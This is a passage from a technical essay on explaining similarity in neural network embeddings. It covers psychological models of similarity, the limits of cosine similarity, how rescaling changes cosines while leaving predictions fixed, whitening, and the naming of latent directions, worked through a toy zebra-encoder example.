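People can judge one pair of things both more similar and more different than another pair. In one group of students, 67% judged West and East Germany more similar to each other than Ceylon and Nepal were. In another group, 70% judged the two Germanys more different from each other than Ceylon and Nepal were. The students knew more about the Germanys, so they could think of more shared features and more differences. The contrast model allows this if people give shared features more weight when they judge similarity than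 when they judge difference.

### How a comparison fixes the respects

The contrast model needs a list of features to start from. But *On the similarity of features* argues that people identify features by judging similarity, so nobody can list them in advance, independently of context. *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) reports experimental support for the related idea that comparing two things helps determine which features they have.

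In one experiment, students saw an ambiguous figure that could have either three or four prongs, depending on whether the rightmost bump counted as one. They tended to describe three prongs when the figure appeared beside a clearly three-pronged one, and four when it appeared beside a four-pronged one. Across 17 sets of ambiguous figures, an average of 15.75 descriptions per set matched the neighbouring figure and 4.86 conflicted with it.

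The direction of a comparison also affected which features people mentioned. Students were more likely to mention that both animals live on farms when asked how similar dogs are to cows than when asked how similar cows are to dogs. Over 17 pairs of words, the shared features they listed were more closely associated with the second word in 368 cases and with the first in 312, a modest difference. Swapping the words raised or lowered a pair's average similarity rating by about one point on a 20-point scale.

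In a third experiment, the similarity ranking of two word pairs reversed when students saw the pairs together instead of separately. When they saw the pairs separately, students rated the similarity of sunrise-sunset 4.6 on a nine-point scale and sunrise-sunbeam 5.2. When they saw all three words together, the ratings were 6.4 and 5.7. Medin and colleagues suggest that people who see opposites alone concentrate on the one way they differ, and that a third word draws attention to what the opposites share.

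Medin and colleagues agreed with Goodman that two things can only be similar in some respect, but their results suggest that comparing the two things determines many of these respects in a systematic way. They also rejected his claim that similarity is redundant once the respect is named. A judgment of similarity usually combines many properties, and how people combine them also needs explaining. Calling two things similar also suggests that they may share properties nobody has noticed yet.

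### What a cosine can reproduce

An encoder like the one in the zebra example computes each vector before any comparison. Image A has the vector (3, 3) whether someone compares it with B or C, so its features cannot shift the way those of the ambiguous figure did. Nor can a new candidate in the collection change the order of the existing ones, the way Norway did in the Austria example. To reproduce such effects, a user has to include the context in the calculation, for example by choosing a foil, which is a set of contrasting examples that helps to determine the respect in which the images are compared.

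| Pattern in human judgments | Cosine | Dot product |
|---|---|---|
| x is more similar to y than y is to x | No | No |
| A new candidate changes which of two others is closer | No | No |
| One pair is both more similar and more different than another | No | No |
| A thing resembles something else more than itself | No | Yes |
| x is like y, and y is like z, but x is unlike z | Within limits | Yes |

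The third row assumes that difference is just low similarity. The fourth row comes from recognition experiments that Tversky cited, in which people sometimes identified an item as another item more often than as itself. A vector's cosine with itself is always 1, the maximum. But B's dot product with A is 12, higher than its dot product of 10 with itself, because A's vector is longer.

Cosine similarity is symmetric, but rankings based on it can be asymmetric. In the zebra example, the best match for C is A, but the best match for A is B. Other measures are asymmetric by design. Opitz and colleagues describe encoders that represent each text as a box and divide the overlap of two boxes by the size of one of them. ColBERT, a search model, finds the best match in a document for each piece of the query and adds up those matches. Swapping the query and the document generally changes the total.

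Distances obey the triangle inequality, so the distance from Jamaica to Russia cannot exceed the distance from Jamaica to Cuba plus the distance from Cuba to Russia. In an example Tversky took from William James, Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are near each other, and Cuba is similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. Tversky thought such examples cast doubt on the inequality as a rule for human judgments but did not necessarily refute it.

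Tversky and Gati, in *Similarity, separability, and the triangle inequality*, later reported experiments against the inequality in combination with a further assumption, that distances along a line add up. Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2017), in *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments*, pointed out that a test on similarity ratings also needs a rule for turning similarities into distances. They used a common rule from psychology, similarity = e^(−distance), which changes the sum of distances into a product of similarities:

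Sim(x, z) ≥ Sim(x, y) × Sim(y, z)

For Jamaica, Cuba and Russia, 41.4% of participants gave ratings that broke this inequality, against 25% expected from random ratings. Violations were significantly more common than chance for 4 of 19 sets of countries and 10 of 21 sets of other things, such as razor, knife and fork. The overall result for countries was no longer significant when the researchers left out ratings that made a violation impossible. The experiment shows that people's ratings sometimes break the inequality, but it doesn't measure how often they do so in general, because the researchers picked sets in which they expected violations.

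Cosines have a lower limit of their own because angles obey the triangle inequality. Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, turned the rule for angles into one for cosines:

cos(x, z) ≥ cos(x, y) cos(y, z) − √[(1 − cos²(x, y))(1 − cos²(y, z))]

*Accelerating Spherical k-Means* (2021) uses this limit to skip unnecessary comparisons when grouping vectors. If Cuba had a cosine of 0.9 with both Jamaica and Russia, the cosine between Jamaica and Russia would have to be at least 0.62. If both of Cuba's cosines were 0.7, the minimum would be −0.02, so the vectors for Jamaica and Russia could be at right angles. An encoder can therefore represent the example as long as Cuba's similarities to the other two countries are not too high.

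In the zebra example, A corresponds to Cuba, since it shares grass with the horse and an animal with the other zebra. Its cosines with them are 0.89 and 0.71. The cosine between B and C is 0.32, exactly the lowest value possible under Schubert's rule. This is well below 0.63, the product of the other two cosines, so the three violate the inequality that Yearsley and colleagues tested. Their results therefore count against distances combined with the exponential rule, but they do not show that cosines cannot match human judgments. The model of similarity they favour itself uses squared cosines in its simplest form.

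### Three questions in one

Someone who asks why two things are similar may want to know why a model places them close together, what the things themselves have in common, or why people judge them to be alike. One can check an answer about the model by changing an input and recomputing the similarity. Checking an answer about the things themselves requires examining them, and checking an answer about people requires studying their judgments.

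In the zebra example, the horse and the zebra on grass belong to the same biological family, which may be part of why someone who knows about animals judges them to be alike. This doesn't explain their cosine, because shared ancestry makes no difference to the model. A cow on grass is from a different family, but like the horse it has hooves and no stripes, so the encoder gives both the same vector, and the cow's cosine with the zebra is also 0.89.

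A false belief can also explain why a person judges two things to be similar. Someone who sees a photograph of a horse painted with stripes may judge it to be like A because they think both animals are zebras. The encoder gives both photographs the vector (3, 3) because both show stripes, hooves and grass, whatever the animals are.

A heatmap from an attribution method is evidence about the model. If it highlights the grass in A, the grass helps explain the cosine, but it may not be the most important thing the two scenes have in common, or something a person would mention.

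### Kinds of similarity in a network

Two models trained on the same data can place the same pair close together for different reasons. *TACENR* distinguishes three sources of closeness between the vectors of nodes in a graph, such as a social network whose nodes are people. Two people may be near each other in the network, as friends are. They may have similar roles in it even if they are far apart, for example because each has many friends who do not know one another. Or they may have similar attributes, such as age or occupation.

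To explain one node's vector, the method collects the nodes whose vectors are most and least similar to it. It then fits a linear regression that predicts those similarities from distance in the network, node attributes, and measures of role. The regression weights show which features are associated with similarity between vectors.

Nearness in the network was especially important for the encoder node2vec, which learns from random walks along the links. For graph neural networks, which build a node's vector from information about its neighbours, the average number of links those neighbours had was among the most influential features. Two people might therefore be close in one model because they are friends, and in another because their friends are equally well connected.

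The regression finds associations, which are weaker evidence than the effect of changing the graph would be. In the test data's citation networks, linked papers tend to have the same topic, so it can be hard to tell whether two papers are close in the latent space because of a link or because of shared content.

Similarity between texts is also ambiguous. Opitz and colleagues note that a high similarity score may reflect any of several things, including similar meaning, a looser relation between topics, relevance to a query, and overlap in wording. For example, a doctor and a hospital are closely related but are not similar kinds of thing.

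### Frequent words

An encoder's similarities can also depend on something outside the two inputs and people's judgments of them. BERT, a text encoder that Google released in 2018, gives each word a vector that depends on the sentence around it. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) compared the cosine between a word's BERT vectors in two sentences with expert judgments of whether the word has the same meaning in both. For example, "avoid" has the same meaning in avoiding the company of gamblers and avoiding a ball, but "carry" has different meanings in carrying camping gear and sound carrying over water.

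The researchers counted a cosine above 0.8 as "same meaning", a threshold they chose to fit the human labels. Among the most frequent tenth of the examples, experts had judged 54% to have the same meaning, but only 25% had a cosine above the threshold. Frequent words also had lower cosines when the researchers looked only at pairs with the same meaning, and when they controlled for the word's number of senses, whether it was a noun or a verb, and whether its form was the same in both sentences.

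A second dataset, with human ratings from 1 to 10, also included pairs of different words. More frequent words again had lower cosines at a given human rating. The effect was too small for a simple correction to help much. Cosine alone explained 44.3% of the variation in human ratings, and adding frequency raised this to 44.6%.

Zhou and colleagues looked for the cause in the shape of the latent space. For each of 39,621 words, they took ten sentences containing the word and measured the radius of the smallest ball that held its ten vectors. The radius tended to be larger for more frequent words, with a correlation of 0.62 between radius and log frequency. If a word's vectors are more spread out, a smaller share of them may fall within a narrow angle of another word's vector. They worked out this argument only in two dimensions, and it does not explain why a frequent word is less similar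 to itself across sentences.

Two uses of a common word may have a low cosine in BERT even when people would judge their meanings to be the same, partly because the word appeared so often in BERT's training text. BERT learned mainly by predicting missing words, with no direct pressure to make cosines match meaning, so these figures do not necessarily apply to newer encoders trained on similarity itself.

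## Whether a model determines how similar two inputs are

Running the same encoder on the same two photographs always gives the same cosine similarity. In many networks, though, some changes to the internal arithmetic would alter the cosine without altering any prediction. The cosine may then reflect how the network happens to store information rather than how it uses it.

### The rescaling argument

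Suppose a network's last hidden layer produces a vector h, and a final layer multiplies it by a matrix of weights W to get the scores Wh. Take any invertible matrix D, meaning one whose effect another matrix, D⁻¹, can undo. Replace h by Dh and W by WD⁻¹. The scores stay the same for every input:

(WD⁻¹)(Dh) = Wh

The dot product of two hidden vectors u and v does not. In matrix notation it was uᵀv, and it becomes

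(Du)ᵀ(Dv) = uᵀDᵀDv

The lengths change in the same way, so with G = DᵀD the cosine becomes

cos(Du, Dv) = uᵀGv / (√(uᵀGu) √(vᵀGv))

The simplest D is diagonal, meaning it multiplies each coordinate by its own number. In the zebra example, suppose D leaves the first coordinate unchanged and divides the second by 3.

| | Original encoder | Second coordinate divided by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors of A, B and C | (3, 3), (1, 3), (3, 0) | (3, 1), (1, 1), (3, 0) |
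| Probabilities of "zebra" | 0.73, 0.27, 0.73 | 0.73, 0.27, 0.73 |
| Cosine of A and B (horse on grass) | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Cosine of A and C (zebra on bare ground) | 0.71 | 0.95 |

The nearest neighbour of the zebra on grass is now the other zebra. The zebra classifier doesn't use the second coordinate, so its weights don't need to change. If the network also had a "grass" output that used the second coordinate, tripling its weight on that coordinate would keep its score the same too.

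The 3 in the encoder's formula was an arbitrary choice. If the second coordinate is cg instead of 3g, the horse comes first when c is above √3, about 1.73, and the other zebra comes first when c is below it. The classifier's predictions are compatible with any c. Dot products have the same problem. When c goes from 3 to 1, the dot product of A and B falls from 12 to 4, while that of A and C stays at 9.

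Many networks apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0. Multiplying a coordinate by a positive number before ReLU gives the same result as multiplying it after, so the coordinate can be rescaled by changing the weights of the preceding layer. The rescaled network has the same architecture as the original, and training could have produced it.

### Recommender systems

In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) worked out the consequences for recommender systems, which predict what a person will watch or buy. The data form a table X with a row for each user and a column for each item. The model approximates X by XABᵀ, where A and B have one row per item and k columns. The rows of B are the item vectors, and a user's vector is the sum of the rows of A for the items the user has consumed. The predicted score is the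 dot product of the user's vector and the item's vector. After training, practitioners often look for similar items by computing cosines between item vectors, although the model never compared two items.

Steck and colleagues compared two common training objectives:

1. ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²
2. ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The first term in each objective measures the prediction error. The second term penalises large values to keep the model from fitting the training data too closely, and λ sets the strength of this penalty.

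The first objective depends on A and B only through the product ABᵀ. Multiplying a column of A by 10 and dividing the matching column of B by 10 leaves the product and the objective unchanged, but it shrinks one coordinate of every item vector tenfold and changes the cosines between items. The second objective penalises the user and item vectors separately, so the same rescaling can change its value. For example, if a user's coordinate in one dimension is 2 and an item's is 8, their product is 16 and their squares add up to 68. Coordinates of 4 and 4 give the same product, but their squares add up to 32. The second objective therefore has one best scaling, and its solution is unique except for rotations.

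Developers have good reasons to use the first objective. For linear models, it is equivalent to training on inputs with randomly deleted entries, and Steck and colleagues cite experiments in which it predicted new data better than the second objective did.

When the vectors have as many coordinates as there are items, a standard decomposition of the data gives a square matrix V whose rows all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. One of the scalings that the first objective allows makes B equal to V. The rows of B are the item vectors, so every item then has a cosine of 0 with every other item. Another allowed scaling gives identical predictions but varying degrees of similarity between items. It also makes the cosine between two users the same as the cosine between their rows in the raw data, so what the model learned doesn't affect it.

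Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in 5 clusters, with users who preferred some clusters to others. They trained models with 50 coordinates and checked whether the cosines between items recovered the clusters. Three scalings of the first objective's solution produced very different patterns of similarity, and the second objective's solution produced another. The choice of scaling can therefore matter even when none of the scalings is extreme, but the comparison was visual and did not measure the size of the effect.

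### Trained classifiers

Steck and colleagues expected similar trouble in deep networks but analysed only linear models. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, tested two small neural networks, one trained on handwritten digits and the other on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Cain multiplied a hidden layer of each network by an invertible matrix D and the classifier's weights by D⁻¹. Every predicted class stayed the same, but the cosine between two images changed by an average of 0.13 for the digits and 0.05 for the photographs.

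Cain also listed each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change. The Jaccard overlap of the two lists, which is the number of images on both divided by the number on at least one, averaged about 0.72 in both experiments. Two lists of ten with that overlap have about 8.4 images in common, so about 16% of the neighbours changed, not the roughly 28% that Cain infers.

The effect grew as D stretched the space more unevenly. When the largest stretch was 20 times the smallest, 37% of the CIFAR-10 images got a new nearest neighbour. Because Cain chose these matrices, the experiment shows how far neighbours can change while predictions stay fixed, but not how much neighbours differ between separately trained networks.

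### Models with nearly equal outputs

Identifiability theory is the study of how far a model's outputs determine its internal vectors. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) analyzes models that apply a softmax to the dot products f(x) · g(y), where f(x) is the vector for the input x and g(y) is the vector for a possible output y, such as a class or the next word. Ordinary classifiers and language models such as GPT-2 have this form. A known theorem states that if two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their vectors do not all lie in a smaller subspace, then an invertible linear map turns one model's input vectors into the other's. The input vectors of two models with identical predictions can therefore still differ by an invertible linear map, which is the same freedom that the rescaling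 argument uses.

Separately trained models never output exactly the same probabilities. A common measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are equal. Nielsen and colleagues proved that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map comes close to turning one model's vectors for the inputs into the other's.

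The proof starts with a model that places each class's input vectors in a cluster near the class's own vector. In a second model, the clusters swap positions, along with their class vectors. Each input is still nearest to its own class's vector, but the clusters have different neighbours. Lengthening the class vectors brings every prediction closer to certainty, so the two models' probabilities converge. In a simulation, increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The models' mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map relates two sets of vectors, never rose above 0.001.

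Nielsen and colleagues also saw clusters swap positions in real training. They trained CIFAR-10 networks that represented each image with only two coordinates. In one network the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another they lay between the cars and the horses, although the two had almost the same test loss. The KL divergence between these networks was about 1.1, so their predictions were not nearly equal, and the example illustrates the mechanism in the proof but not the case of almost perfect agreement.

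Other kinds of agreement constrain the vectors more. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, proved that if two models' logits are close, their vectors are close to being linearly related. A small KL divergence guarantees close logits only if no class ever gets a very low probability. For 100 classes, the bound multiplies the KL divergence by at least 8,000, so the guarantee is almost useless in practice. Even close logits determine the vectors only up to a linear map, which can change the cosines.

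### Rotations

Some changes of coordinates preserve cosine similarity. A rotation R does, because RᵀR = I and so (Ru)ᵀ(Rv) = uᵀv. Multiplying all coordinates by the same positive number also does, because it changes lengths but not angles. If separately trained networks differed mainly by rotations, the freedom to choose D would rarely matter.

Researchers who compare whole networks disagree about which changes to ignore. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a 2023 survey, reports the argument that every invertible linear map should be ignored because the next linear layer can undo it. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) argues for ignoring only rotations, partly because rotating a linear model's inputs does not affect how gradient descent, the standard training procedure, proceeds, whereas stretching them unevenly does. The disagreement is partly about whether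 two networks count as the same when they compute the same function, or only when they would also learn in the same way.

For encoders trained on images and captions, there is evidence that the differences between models are close to rotations. Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, compared OpenAI's CLIP with separately trained models, including another version of CLIP and Google's SigLIP. They subtracted each model's average vector and found the rotation that best mapped one model's image vectors onto the other's. On photographs of pets, this raised the cosine between the two models' vectors for the same image from near 0 to between 0.8 and 0.9. The same rotation, fitted only to images, also brought the two models' caption vectors much closer together. More flexible maps fitted the images better but worked poorly on captions.

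So two of these encoders probably give similar cosines for the same pair of inputs. They can still rank pairs with close scores differently, because a cosine of 0.85 between matched vectors corresponds to an angle of about 32 degrees.

### Encoders trained on cosine

Bouhsine (2026, *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*) accepts the result of Steck and colleagues but attributes it to training on dot products and then computing cosines. Contrastive methods typically rescale vectors to length 1 before computing the loss. The loss then depends on the cosines, so a D that changes them generally changes the loss.

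Scaling the vectors to length 1 only after training does not remove the difference between the two encoders. Image A's vector becomes (0.71, 0.71) in the original zebra encoder and (0.95, 0.32) in the rescaled one.

Bouhsine's proof that length-1 vectors rule out uneven scaling omits a condition that Gupta and colleagues state in a related theorem, which is that the data must contain vectors in enough different directions. For example, the vectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) are at right angles. Multiplying their first coordinates by 1.22 and their second by 0.71 gives (0.87, 0.50) and (0.87, −0.50), which still have length 1 but now have a cosine of 0.5. Adding the vector (1, 0) to the data would rule out this scaling, because its length would become 1.22. For 768 coordinates, ruling out every linear map except rotations takes at least 295,296 vectors, far fewer than the number of images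 used to train a large encoder.

The layer the user takes the vectors from also matters. Bouhsine counts SimCLR among the safe methods, but SimCLR's loss compares the outputs of a small network that developers later discard. That network starts with a linear layer, which could have absorbed any D. The loss therefore fixes the cosines at the discarded output but not in the layer people use.

CLIP is a harder case because its loss compares images with captions but never with other images. If the vectors could have any length, multiplying the image vectors by D and the caption vectors by D⁻¹ would leave every image–caption score unchanged, as with users and items. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) reviews the claim that image–image similarity in CLIP is unreliable for reasons like this. Some of the evidence comes from *Cross the Gap* (2025), which tested image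 search after converting image vectors into text-based ones. The conversion helped models trained only on image–caption pairs but made little difference for SLIP, whose training also pulls together altered copies of the same image.

The theorem by Gupta and colleagues limits this objection. If two models produce vectors of length 1 and give exactly the same image–caption cosines for a varied enough collection, they must also give the same image–image cosines. Real models match only approximately. Across versions of CLIP, Gupta and colleagues found that image–caption cosines matched closely and image–image cosines less so. In CLIP, an explanation of why a photograph matches the caption "zebra" therefore has a firmer basis than an explanation of why two photographs match.

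Even when the loss fixes the scaling, the result depends on which pairs the designers trained on. Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026), in *The Loss Is Not Enough*, treat each photograph as the product of underlying factors, such as the animal and the background, and represent those factors together as a point on a sphere. If the two copies of a photograph can differ in every factor, the encoder with the lowest contrastive loss reproduces the true distances between the points. If some factors never differ between copies, an encoder that shrinks distances along the factors that do differ can get a lower loss than one that reproduces the true distances.

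They checked this in simulations with five ways of generating the data. When every factor could vary, a linear fit between the encoder's vectors and the true factors explained at least 99% of the variance. When one factor stayed fixed within each pair, the fit explained between 5% and 72% for a general-purpose network, but at least 88% for networks designed to reverse the generating process. Architecture can therefore make up for limited training pairs.

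In the zebra example, training on pairs that show the same animal on different ground would favour a smaller grass coordinate. If c fell below 1.73, the other zebra would become A's nearest neighbour. The cosine would then be a fact about the encoder, but it would largely reflect the designers' decision that the ground should not matter.

Deployment can determine how similarity is measured even when training does not. If a photo search sorts by cosine similarity, dividing the grass coordinate by 3 would make it return the other zebra first, so the change affects that system's results however the developers trained the encoder. This does not make the ranking a good guide to what the encoder learned about animals.

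### The scaling that training selects

These defences do not cover the hidden layers of an ordinary classifier, where neither the loss nor the application uses a cosine. Still, training gives each network a particular scaling. In the recommender example, the second objective's separate penalties on users and items determine the scaling. Steck and colleagues leave open whether that scaling gives the best similarities.

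The training procedure may also favour some scalings without any explicit penalty. Stochastic gradient descent adjusts a network in small steps, each based on a random sample of the data. In *Neural Thermodynamics*, Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025) argue that the randomness and size of these steps together push the network towards particular solutions among those that fit the data equally well. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) uses this effect to explain why separate networks might arrive at the same representation, but leaves open how far the result extends to other training algorithms.

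If this is right, the cosines in a hidden layer carry some information about how the network learned, but they depend on the training procedure as well as the task. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?*, give an example from ordinary training, where no researcher inserted a matrix. They built pairs of text encoders, one from a language model and the other from the same model after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The two encoders' average benchmark scores differed by less than 0.7 points. The reinforcement learning had preserved the overall arrangement of the vectors, and a linear readout fitted to one language model also worked on the other. But the reinforcement learning had changed which texts were nearest neighbours, and the later contrastive training did not reverse this.

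The cosine similarity between two images in a hidden layer can support a claim about one trained network, such as the claim that this layer places the images close together. It is weak evidence about what all networks that perform the task well have in common.

### Whitening

Researchers who need a cosine that does not depend on D can choose the scaling by convention. Whitening stretches the space so that a reference set of vectors varies equally in every direction. If Σ is the average of hhᵀ over the reference set, whitening multiplies each vector by Σ^(−1/2), and the dot product of u and v becomes uᵀΣ⁻¹v. If someone had already multiplied all the vectors by D, Σ would be DΣDᵀ, and D would cancel:

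(Du)ᵀ(DΣDᵀ)⁻¹(Dv) = uᵀΣ⁻¹v

The original and rescaled zebra encoders therefore give the same cosines after whitening. These values still depend on the reference set and on whether one subtracts its average vector first.

| Treatment of the vectors | Cosine of A and B | Cosine of A and C |
|---|---|---|
| None, original encoder | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| None, rescaled encoder | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Whitened on A, B and C | 0.69 | 0.39 |
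| The same, after subtracting the average | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| The same, with a horse on bare ground added to the set | 0 | 0 |

The ties in the last two rows are partly due to the tiny reference set. When a reference set has as many independent vectors as coordinates, whitening without subtracting the average puts every pair in the set at right angles, as in the extreme recommender case. A useful reference set needs many more vectors than coordinates.

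Whitening also gives full weight to directions in which the vectors barely vary. In Cain's digit network, the variance in the most variable direction was about 2,400 times the variance in the least variable one, so whitening stretches the least variable direction about 50 times as much as the most variable one. If the differences along the least variable direction are mostly noise, that noise counts as much as the differences along any other direction.

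Whitening conventions for language models vary. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) estimates Σ from 100,000 internal vectors computed on Wikipedia text. Whitening with this Σ moved the angles between the vectors of 128 randomly chosen people, places and other things close to 90 degrees. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) instead uses the covariance of the model's output vectors, to put independent concepts at right angles.

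The choice can affect a study's conclusions. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) applied whitening to seven language models before running association tests, which use cosines to check whether one group of words is closer than another to words for some attribute. After whitening, some associations were no longer statistically significant, and others became significant.

Steck and colleagues suggest another way to remove the dependence on D, by computing cosines between the model's predictions instead of its internal vectors. This suits a recommender, whose predictions cover every item. It would reveal much less about the zebra classifier, which gives A and C the same score because it ignores the ground.

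Whitening is most useful for comparing hidden layers whose scaling has no other justification. It is unsuitable for explaining a search engine that ranks by ordinary cosine, because whitened cosines may rank the results differently.

### Reasons for choosing cosine

Researchers who explain representations have to choose a similarity measure, and most choose cosine. *RELAX* (Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues, 2021) hides parts of an image and measures the cosine between the vectors of the masked and original images. The paper gives three reasons for using cosine. Earlier work argues that the angle between a network's vectors carries most of the meaning and their length carries little. Many encoders trained without labels use cosine in their loss. Cosine also has no settings to tune, while alternatives such as the radial basis function have settings that are hard to choose without labels to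 check the results against.

The argument from the loss is the strongest for encoders whose users keep the layer that the loss compares. The argument about angles supports ignoring vector length, but scaling the coordinates unevenly changes the angles too. Cosine has no settings to tune, but it gives every coordinate of the stored vector equal weight, so using it means accepting whatever scaling the training produced.

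Wickstrøm and colleagues consider cosine similarity suitable even for encoders trained without it, and also apply their method to supervised networks. A heatmap for a hidden layer of a supervised classifier may depend on a scaling that the classifier's predictions do not determine. A user can test this by whitening the vectors and recomputing the heatmap. If the important regions change, they depend on the choice of measure as well as on the network.

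## Explaining single dimensions and named directions

An encoder's coordinates have no names, but someone could try to name them afterwards. If one coordinate depended only on grass, a user could explain it with any attribution method, just as they could explain a classifier's probability of "zebra". The user could also say which named coordinates two photographs share.

### Rotating the zebra example

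The zebra encoder makes this look easy, because its first coordinate depends only on the animal and its second only on the ground. Turning all its vectors clockwise by 45 degrees gives a second encoder:

f′(s, h, g) = ((3g + 2s + h)/√2, (3g − 2s − h)/√2)

| Image | Original vector | Rotated vector |
|---|---|---|
| A, a zebra on grass | (3, 3) | (4.24, 0) |
| B, a horse on grass | (1, 3) | (2.83, 1.41) |
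| C, a zebra on bare ground | (3, 0) | (2.12, −2.12) |

A rotation preserves lengths, dot products and cosines, so a photo search returns the same images in the same order with either encoder. But each new coordinate mixes animal and ground. For image A, the Shapley values for the first coordinate are 1.41 for stripes, 0.71 for hooves and 2.12 for grass. For the second, they are −1.41, −0.71 and 2.12. Heatmaps showing only the absolute values would be identical for the two coordinates.

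A loss that depends only on cosines is the same for both encoders, so training on it does not favour the readable axes. Other parts of a network can favour some axes over others. For example, an encoder that ends with ReLU cannot return negative numbers, so it could not produce the rotated version, where image C has a negative coordinate. That doesn't guarantee that the remaining axes are readable.

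A single coordinate in a real latent space often reflects several concepts. Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, examined AlphaEarth, a Google encoder that returns 64 numbers for every ten-metre square of land. They sorted the classes on published maps into 20 groups, such as water and cropland. They counted a coordinate as matching a group if its value alone separated at least one class in the group from other land with a score of 0.65 or more, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The median coordinate matched 12 of the 20 groups. When they rotated the vectors so that the coordinates followed the directions of greatest variation, the median fell only to 9.

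### Disentangled autoencoders

Some developers try to train models to have readable coordinates. A variational autoencoder (VAE) returns a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate, and its decoder reconstructs the input from a random sample drawn using these values. Disentangled VAEs add a training pressure, with strength β, that pushes each coordinate to respond to a single underlying factor, such as the position or size of a shape.

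Crabbé and van der Schaar tested whether heatmaps of single coordinates reveal these factors. They trained 120 VAEs on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 120 on dSprites (simple shapes). Each set had 20 models for every combination of two VAE types and three values of β (1, 5 and 10). The MNIST models had three coordinates and the dSprites models had six. For each coordinate, the researchers made a heatmap of how much each pixel contributed to its value. They then correlated the heatmaps of each pair of coordinates within a model.

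If stronger disentanglement made the coordinates depend on different parts of the image, their heatmaps would become less correlated as β rose. On MNIST, the heatmaps did become slightly less correlated (the rank correlation between β and heatmap similarity was −0.15), but on dSprites they became more correlated (0.43).

Crabbé and van der Schaar explain that different factors can depend on the same pixels. A shape's edges show both its position and its size, so two perfectly specialised coordinates could have the same heatmap. Likewise, an encoder with one coordinate for a zebra's stripe width and another for stripe direction would produce two heatmaps that highlight the stripes. Some heatmaps were also inconsistent, even in the models the researchers chose for having the least correlated heatmaps. For example, one coordinate depended on the inside of a square in one image and only on its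 edges in a similar image.

This result is evidence against using heatmaps to find out what a coordinate means, but it doesn't show that the coordinates have no meaning. With dSprites, someone can move a shape without resizing it and see which coordinate changes. This is harder with ordinary photographs because nobody has a complete list of factors to vary.

### Splitting a similarity into parts

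Naming the coordinates would help explain similarity because a dot product is a sum with one term per coordinate. For A and B, the animal coordinate contributes 3 × 1 = 3 and the ground coordinate contributes 3 × 3 = 9. Dividing each term by the product of the two vectors' lengths gives that coordinate's contribution to the cosine.

| Pair | Dot product: animal + ground | Cosine: animal + ground |
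|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 + 9 = 12 | 0.22 + 0.67 = 0.89 |
| A and C | 9 + 0 = 9 | 0.71 + 0 = 0.71 |

Explaining why two images are similar now means listing the named components they share and how much each contributes. The horse on grass ranks first because its advantage from the ground is larger than its disadvantage from the animal. A component that only one image has adds nothing to the dot product, but it lengthens that image's vector and so lowers the cosine, which is how the grass in A reduces its similarity to C.

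The choice of axes changes how the total is split between coordinates, but not the total itself. In the rotated encoder, the second coordinate of A is 0, so the first coordinate supplies all 12 for A and B and all 9 for A and C. This split is arithmetically correct, but it no longer distinguishes a shared animal from shared ground.

A user can split the sum along any direction in the latent space, not just the encoder's own coordinates. The amount of a direction in an image is the dot product of the image's vector with a vector of length 1 in that direction. In the rotated encoder, the direction (0.71, 0.71) gives 3 for A, 3 for B and 0 for C, which recovers the original ground coordinate. The hard part is finding and naming such directions.

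### Directions with names chosen in advance

One way to find a direction is to collect labelled examples of a concept. Crabbé and van der Schaar describe concept vectors as a dictionary that links human concepts, such as stripes, to vectors in the latent space. They note that most methods need labelled examples, although some early work tries to avoid them.

A simple way to find a concept vector is to take the average vector of images that show the concept and subtract the average vector of images that don't. In the zebra example, the two images with grass average (2, 3), and the only image without grass is C, at (3, 0). The difference is (−1, 3), which points mostly towards grass but also partly away from zebras. Adding an image of a horse on bare ground, at (1, 0), changes the second average to (2, 0) and the difference to (0, 3), which points only towards grass. A concept vector therefore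 also captures anything else that differs between the two sets of examples.

In this encoder, stripes move a vector by (2, 0) and hooves move it by (1, 0). Both directions are the same, so no choice of examples would separate stripes from hooves. The label "stripes" would be right for that direction, but hooves also move vectors in that direction.

If an encoder shares its latent space with a text encoder, words can replace the labelled examples. In *What's in an Earth Embedding?*, Betti, Ricke and colleagues (2026) did this for location encoders, which turn a latitude and longitude into a vector. One of the encoders they studied, GeoCLIP, already had a matching text encoder, and they trained text encoders to match the others. They collected 2,000 common nouns from captions of satellite images and used SpLiCE to write each location's vector as a weighted sum of roughly 5 to 20 of these nouns'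 vectors. Nobody has to work out afterwards what a direction means, but the method can only find concepts on the list of nouns.

The direction for a word may also differ from the direction for images of the same thing. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) keeps separate directions for images and captions, and reports that the resulting components respond to more coherent sets of inputs. It measures coherence by whether those inputs are close together in the latent space of another encoder, MetaCLIP, so the check on the names relies on a similarity that is itself unexplained.

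### Independent components

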